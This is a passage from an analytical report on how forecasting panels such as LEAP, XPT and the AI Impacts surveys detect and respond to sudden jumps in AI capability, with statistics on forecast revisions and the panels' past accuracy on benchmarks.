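Here *R* is the average revision by people who answered twice, *N* is the newcomers' mean forecast, and *L* is the earlier mean forecast of those who left. Suppose eight members of a panel of ten forecast 40, and the panel's mean is 51. If two of the eight raise their forecasts to 95, the mean rises to 62. The mean also rises to 62 if two newcomers who forecast 95 replace those two, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

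The Forecasting Research Institute separated the two effects for LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 by comparing the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave in Wave 1, in summer 2025, and in Wave 8, nine months later. The question uses the technological Richter scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

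Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If these large moves were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the large moves alone are weak evidence that the panel's view changed. Some of them are probably noise, since people rarely answer a hard question the same way twice. Organisers could measure this noise by asking some panellists the same question again after a week.

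An average revision of 0.20 could come from everyone moving up slightly, or from one expert in ten moving up two levels while the rest stayed put. A minority that had just noticed a jump would produce the second pattern, so organisers should publish the distribution of revisions as well as the average.

The AI Impacts surveys don't follow the same people, so the 13-year shift in the forecast date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical, so new wording is an unlikely explanation. But Grace and colleagues widened the survey from two publication venues to six, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Comparing only the two original venues would remove part of the difference between the samples, though most of the respondents would still be different people.

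*Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey, shows that the size of a shift can depend on which respondents are compared. Its team asked a new sample of researchers about human-level AI and recontacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. The new sample's forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents, whose answers the team had recombined with its own method. Among the 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but that shift wasn't statistically significant and may be chance.

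The new sample also answered an easier question. The 2016 question was about HLMI, which covers every task, while the new one required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, so if the date barely moved, researchers may have become more pessimistic about the original milestone, as the matched answers suggest.

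Forecasts for some specific tasks moved the other way. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. The paper on the 2019 survey suggests that this reflected progress in language processing from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Anyone who followed only the date for human-level AI would have missed this change, so a panel meant to detect trend breaks should include questions about particular abilities.

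A repeated panel should also publish its results quickly. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round of the group's survey. It came out in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024. If METR's time horizon doubled every 110 days, it would have doubled almost six times between those dates.

The survey may also be losing the respondents with the best evidence. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If that continues, the survey could become slower to detect a jump, even if its questions and venues stay the same.

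### Counting surprises

Organisers can also check outcomes against the panel's earlier forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, an outcome should exceed the 75% quantile a quarter of the time. For *n* independent outcomes, the chance that at least *k* of them exceed it is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.25^*j* × 0.75^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* outcomes from *n*. With eight outcomes, the chance of at least four surprises is 11%, the chance of at least five is 2.7%, and the chance of at least six is 0.4%. Six surprises would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

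The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but outcomes on AI benchmarks usually aren't, because one strong new model can set records on several benchmarks in the same week. The next table shows how the chance of a false alarm grows if the benchmarks move in groups, so that either every score in a group exceeds its upper quartile or none does.

| How the eight benchmarks move | Chance of six or more surprises |
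|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4% |
| In four pairs | 5% |
| In two groups of four | 6% |
| All together | 25% |

If all eight scores move together, six surprises are no more informative than one. But a real jump would also push many scores up at once, so organisers can't dismiss a cluster of surprises. They can look for evidence less closely tied to these scores, such as results from another company, a later quarter or a different kind of task.

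The same caution applies to agreement between forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. The agreement does strengthen it, but less than three independent results would, because the people producing all three forecasts have been watching the same AI systems.

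Overconfidence can also produce surprises when no trend has broken. If a panel's ranges are so narrow that 35% of outcomes normally exceed the upper quartile, the chance of six or more surprises in eight rises to 2.5%. Organisers can check for overconfidence by counting the outcomes that fall below the panel's lower quartile. An overconfident panel should see too many, while a panel that has missed an acceleration should see very few.

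The test can also miss real breaks. If faster progress raises each outcome's chance of exceeding the upper quartile from 25% to 60%, the chance that at least six of eight outcomes exceed it is only 32%. Waiting for more outcomes helps but delays the warning.

Counting results before the deadline introduces a bias. The best score so far can only rise, so organisers may learn early that it has passed the upper quartile, but they have to wait until the deadline to be sure that it hasn't. If they count only the questions already settled halfway through the year, every one of them will be a surprise. To avoid this, they can ask for separate forecasts for each quarter.

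A second wave of forecasts can then help distinguish a single jump from a break in the trend. Suppose the panellists start from the new level but still assume the old rate of progress. If there was a single jump, about a quarter of the next outcomes should exceed the new upper quartiles. If the rate has changed, outcomes above those quartiles will remain more common than that.

### Small updates and large ones

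A panel can detect a break only if its members revise their forecasts far enough. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how people revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament about world events. The main sample was 515 forecasters who worked alone and could update whenever they liked. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points when they updated.

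The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Those who updated more often than the median, and in smaller steps, averaged a Brier score of 0.29 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent updates. People who often re-entered their old forecast also tended to do slightly worse.

The forecasters who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so forecasters wouldn't necessarily improve by making smaller updates. Atanasov and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if every update had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Smaller updates made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while updates 20 to 30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. 65% of people would have done better with larger updates.

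That advantage could disappear after a jump, when even a good first forecast may need a large correction. Suppose a panellist gives a jump a 5% chance and then sees a result that is 20 times as likely if a jump has happened as if it hasn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, so the probability should rise to about 51%. A panellist who never moves by more than ten percentage points per wave would need five waves to reach that figure. If the result were only twice as likely after a jump, the probability should rise to 9.5%, and a move to 51% would be a serious overreaction.

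A record of small updates doesn't show how a panellist will respond to a jump. If a panellist sees a 20% chance of a jump within two years, equally likely in any month, and the first year passes without one, their forecast should fall gradually to about 11%, by less than a percentage point each month. If a jump does come, it should rise to 100% at once. Until then, a panellist who would make that large revision has the same record as one who wouldn't.

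Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common, such as in clinical drug trials, which release a few highly informative results. They doubt that sudden political change poses the same problem, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and small updates were also associated with accuracy on questions where the status quo changed. This is somewhat reassuring for AI panels, but half of the tournament's questions lasted less than about three months, and none of these results is specific to the moment when a long trend breaks.

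### Panels without rounds

A conventional Delphi can take months because everyone must finish one round before the next begins. *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) describes one of the first attempts to avoid this delay, a study of energy developments for The Millennium Project, a futures research group. In a real-time Delphi, panellists fill in an online questionnaire that updates the group's numbers and reasons as answers arrive, and they can revise their answers as often as they like. Gordon found the information comparably rich to that from the slower method, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were equally accurate.

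The main advantage for detecting a jump is that the software can record when each person changed their forecast, so organisers can see whether revisions followed a particular release and whether they lasted. But they need to separate fresh answers from old ones. Suppose two of the eight panellists at 40 return after a release and raise their forecasts to 90, while the other six haven't logged in. The panel's median is still 40, even if everyone who has looked at the new evidence now expects at least 90.

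The order of answers matters too. A reader commenting on i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) points out that panellists see different group results depending on when they join. If the two dissenters answer first, the next person sees a panel that expects 95, but if the dissenters answer last, they see a panel that expects 40. Organisers can hide the group's results until each person has given a first answer, but the order can still affect later revisions.

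Repeated rounds aren't always the main cause of delay. The AI Impacts survey had no rounds, yet its results took 21 months to appear. The three-round Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran its surveys in September 2025 and kept 214 of its 272 experts to the end. Its organisers chose a five-year horizon partly so that experts could consider sudden steps in AI capability. A panel that wants to give early warning should publish basic results within days and the full analysis later.

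### Polling after an event

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes capable of transforming society in the late 2020s. They want monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, with several indicators tracked in real time. They suggest indicators such as the length of task that AI agents can finish alone, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a discontinuity. However, AI companies are best placed to measure it, and each may be reluctant to share its figures unless the others do.

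They also recommend setting triggers for reassessment in advance. Two of their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Smooth progress could also cross these thresholds. To look for a jump, organisers could instead poll the panel again whenever a result exceeds the 90% quantile of the panel's earlier forecast. If they track 20 benchmarks each quarter, even calibrated forecasts will produce about two alarms a quarter, so one alarm should lead to a few short questions rather than a full survey.

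Polling a panel only after impressive releases could push its forecast steadily upward, because quiet months, which should lower the forecast slightly, would pass without a survey. Surveying at regular intervals corrects for this, and a written rule for when to run extra surveys stops organisers from polling whenever the news excites them.

Forecasters may also need to reverse quick revisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a "Q3.5" timelines update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the update's title, an intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 "after all". The group seems to have moved away from that date and then returned to it. That could be a sensible response to changing evidence, but a planner who acted on every update would have changed course twice.

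Surveying more often also makes a panel shrink faster. If 4% of members leave after each wave, as happened between LEAP's second and third waves, a monthly panel keeps 61% of its members after a year and a weekly panel keeps 12%. A five-minute questionnaire should lose fewer people than LEAP's usual 44-minute one, but a weekly panel still probably couldn't last for years.

With a large panel, organisers can reduce the burden and check for overreaction by polling a random half of the members within a few days of a trigger and the other half a month later. If the first half raises its forecasts sharply and the second half barely changes its own, the early response was probably too strong, unless other news has pushed forecasts down in the meantime. LEAP's Wave 8 came close to a natural version of this test. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude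 Mythos that roughly doubled the longest time horizon at 80% reliability. Some panellists may have answered after seeing it, but they chose when to answer, so comparing them with earlier respondents would be less reliable than comparing random halves.

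## How well panels have forecast fast change

Panels have usually forecast too little progress on AI benchmarks, though one large survey came close. The record of these forecasts begins in 2021 and consists mostly of test scores. It rarely includes the share of panellists whose forecasts matched or exceeded the score AI systems reached, which would show whether a minority expected the result when the median forecast was too low.

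### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that the forecasts were for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best system scored 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025.

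The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and Sarma and colleagues report that the results fell in "the far right tail". Reports conflict on which group underestimated progress the most. Sarma and colleagues say it was the superforecasters, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

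At least one crowd later overestimated progress. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the forecast quartiles for a date in 2023 were 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%, but the best score at that date was 69.6%. The forecasters may have overcorrected after the surprise of 2022, but one question is weak evidence for that.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI performance: scores on MATH, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long texts), and whether an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July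 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

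If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, all three scores were above the superforecasters' upper quartile. One was above the experts' upper quartile, one was at it and one was below it. The experts' forecasts were too low, but they had given most of the actual scores a reasonable chance.

These figures don't show whether a minority expected the progress. The 8.6% for Olympiad gold could come from about one expert in twelve being sure of it and the rest giving it almost no chance.

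The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting green hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions. Their median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts' better results on AI may come from a general tendency to expect change, so they are weak evidence that experts can recognise an approaching jump.

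Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute says the formulas did well partly because the questions included slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen.

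The persuasion stages make the result harder to interpret. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants went through four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. On a question about AI computing in 2030, the experts began far above the superforecasters, but after discussion they lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. If the same happened on the benchmark questions, the discussion moved the more accurate group toward the less accurate one. But the computing question is still open, and the tournament had no comparison group that skipped the persuasion stages, so it is unknown whether persuasion made the forecasts better or worse.

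### A survey that came close

A survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is the main counterexample to the claim that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI and runs the FrontierMath benchmark, analysed the answers. The 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

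AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the published forecast was the median of the respondents' medians. The table below compares it with the outcomes on four benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the actual gain the median forecaster expected, measured in log-odds because percentage scores climb fastest in the middle of the scale.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 | Share of gain expected |
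|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |

The median forecast for a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research and is not scored as a percentage. Of the five forecasts, two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high, a much better record than the earlier panels had.

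However, the FrontierMath result is weak evidence about whether forecasters can predict a jump, because the jump had already happened. The best score had been 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to about 25%, within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. The organisers added the o3 scores to the survey's background information a few weeks after it opened. Measured in log-odds, o3 accounts for 78% of the rise from 2% to 40.7%, so respondents who knew about o3 had to forecast only the remaining 22%.

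Optimism about AI doesn't fully explain the good result either. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same people did worse at forecasting the effects of AI outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an outdated number for OpenAI. But many respondents extrapolated from past growth of two to three times a year, and tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting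 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, also asked about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report these figures for experts on Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest problems:

| End of | Median forecast | Median of experts' upper quartiles | Upper quartile of experts' medians |
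|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41.3% | 37.5% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 90% |

If the LEAP question resolves at the same 40.7%, the median forecast was about ten points too low. That outcome would be just inside the typical expert's range, but only a minority of the experts, fewer than a quarter, had a central forecast that high. Published figures are rarely detailed enough to show such a minority.

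LEAP's experts answered about half a year later than the AI Digest's respondents and still did worse. One possible reason is that LEAP's question had a lower starting score. It used Epoch AI's own tests, in which the best model had solved 19% of the problems by April 2025, while the AI Digest's respondents saw 24% after OpenAI announced its result for o3. A forecaster who expected a gain of 16 points would have answered 35% in LEAP's survey and 40% in the AI Digest's.

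The 2030 forecast already looks far too low. LEAP's question excludes the hardest problems, which are in Tier 4. The best model had solved 8.3% of those in September 2025. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that good can presumably solve well over 75% of the easier tiers. The nearly one in four experts who expected at least 90% by 2030 would then be much closer than the median. The forecast will be hard to judge exactly, because Epoch AI released a corrected problem set in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

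The hard programming problems in LEAP's fourth wave, from late 2025, came from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast a best score of 33% by the end of 2030 and 14% in 2026. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the question will resolve at 33% or higher, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected fast progress, with forecasts of 60% or more by 2030.

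But the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If five such models take the test independently, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 22%. The median forecast of the best score was clearly too low, but the experts may have been less wrong about the models' underlying ability.

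In the survey's eighth wave, experts and superforecasters forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability for the end of 2026. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a Claude Mythos result released just before the survey closed was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median could still be right, but only if the record rises by about 18 minutes over the rest of the year.

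Many panellists may have gone wrong by extending the old trend after it had ended. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, the long-run doubling time of 196 days would take it from 1.5 hours in April to 3.7 hours in December, which is close to the median expert's answer. The recent doubling time of about 110 days would take it to 7.5 hours. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours around October 2026 at the faster rate and by early 2027 at the slower one. Superforecasters said 2028, so on this question they expected faster progress than the experts, unlike in the XPT.

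There is no usable panel forecast for one of the fastest rises in an AI test score. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. LEAP's third wave included the test, but only as one of four scores whose average the panellists had to forecast. The best models of September 2025 averaged 30%, with 16% on ARC-AGI-2. A rise to 84.6% on that test alone would lift the average by 17 points, but large enough gains on the other three could do the same, so a panellist's forecast of the average doesn't show what they expected for ARC-AGI-2.

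### Why the forecasts missed

Measuring the errors in log-odds helps to separate a missed jump from a trend that was faster than the panel thought. MATH is the clearest case of a missed jump. The best score gained 2.6 units of log-odds in the roughly ten months before June 2022, but only 0.8 units in the following year. At that slower rate, the June 2022 score would have been about 13%, almost exactly what Steinhardt's forecasters expected. They seem to have judged the ordinary rate of progress well but missed a large jump. Scores a year apart can't prove that the jump came from a single model, and the close match may be partly luck.

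The XPT forecasts look more like an underestimate of the whole trend than a failure to foresee one jump, because participants also expected the causes of progress to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the growth rates implied by their answers with Epoch AI's estimates. For spending on the largest training runs, the superforecasters' answers imply growth of 6 to 11% a year and the experts' 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91%. Participants' rates for algorithmic improvement were also mostly below Epoch AI's range. Many of the experts came from outside AI, and Epoch AI's figures are themselves estimates. Even so, anyone who expects training budgets to grow by 10% a year will forecast low benchmark scores without overlooking a particular breakthrough.

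LEAP's median forecasts for FrontierMath contain a similar assumption. In log-odds, they imply growth of about 0.9 units a year until the end of 2025, then 0.5 until 2027 and 0.3 until 2030. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow to a third of its earlier pace. Some low forecasters argued in their rationales that the fastest progress was over and that the curve would flatten. Some slowing is reasonable to expect, since the last problems on a test are often the hardest. But actual growth in 2025 was about 1.5 units a year, so the forecast was already too low in its first few months.

 

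Steep score curves do not fully explain the Cybench miss. Measuring in log-odds adjusts for how quickly scores rise in the middle of the scale, but the median forecast gain was still about half of the actual gain, which suggests that forecasters also underestimated the gain in ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters allowed for the steep part of the curve and forecast too high a score.

That overestimate may come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these, about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those tests, the maximum score would be about 84%, so a forecast of 88% could not have come true. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were holding scores down, because models had together solved 87% of the problems. Both can be right if models passed some of the flawed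 tests from memory, and OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests make forecasts look too high, so they can't explain why panels were too low elsewhere. Memorised answers make scores rise faster than ability, which could make a reasonable forecast look too low.

The Cybench rationales suggest another explanation. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these could attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do. A panellist who expected a jump in hacking ability could therefore have given a low number, and only the rationale would show why. Organisers can avoid this problem by naming an independent tester in the question.

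### Economists and recessions

Economic forecasters have a much longer record with sudden change, and it isn't encouraging. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally realised that recession years would differ from others, but they badly underestimated the depth of the recessions until the year was almost over. They revised their forecasts faster than in ordinary years, but still too slowly. Private and official forecasts were nearly identical. Forecasters also missed strong booms, so optimism alone can't explain their errors.

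Part of this failure comes from publishing a single number, which can hide the possibility of a recession or a jump. An economist who always saw a 20% chance of a recession could forecast steady growth every year and seem to miss every recession. But this explains less of the failure as evidence of a recession accumulates during the year, and forecasters were still far off when the year was nearly over.

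Panels forecasting AI probably face a harder task than economists. Recessions happen often enough for economists to know roughly how common they are, and researchers can study growth in 63 countries. AI forecasting has perhaps a dozen resolved benchmark questions, and the results of several moved together because the same models set the records. If economists revise their forecasts too slowly even with that much experience, there is little reason to expect AI panels to recognise a jump promptly without a procedure designed for it.

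### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned panels to different procedures and asked them the same AI question. The two FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 come closest, because they share a benchmark and a deadline. But the panels differed in who took part, when they answered, what starting score they saw and whether the organisers asked for quartiles. Any of these differences could explain the nine-point gap between the medians.

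A proper test would recruit one large pool of experts and randomly assign them to panels that answer the same questions. Between rounds, some panels could see only the median forecast and others only the reasons given for forecasts. The organisers would record everyone's first answers and count how many forecasts of a jump remained after each procedure. That part of the result would be available within weeks.

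Measuring accuracy would take much longer, because all the panels face the same outcome on each question and recruiting more panels doesn't provide more jumps. If one benchmark in ten jumps during the study, 50 questions give only about five jumps, and fewer independent ones if a single model causes several. The organisers would also have to include benchmarks that don't jump, since a procedure that makes everyone forecast 95 would get every jump right.
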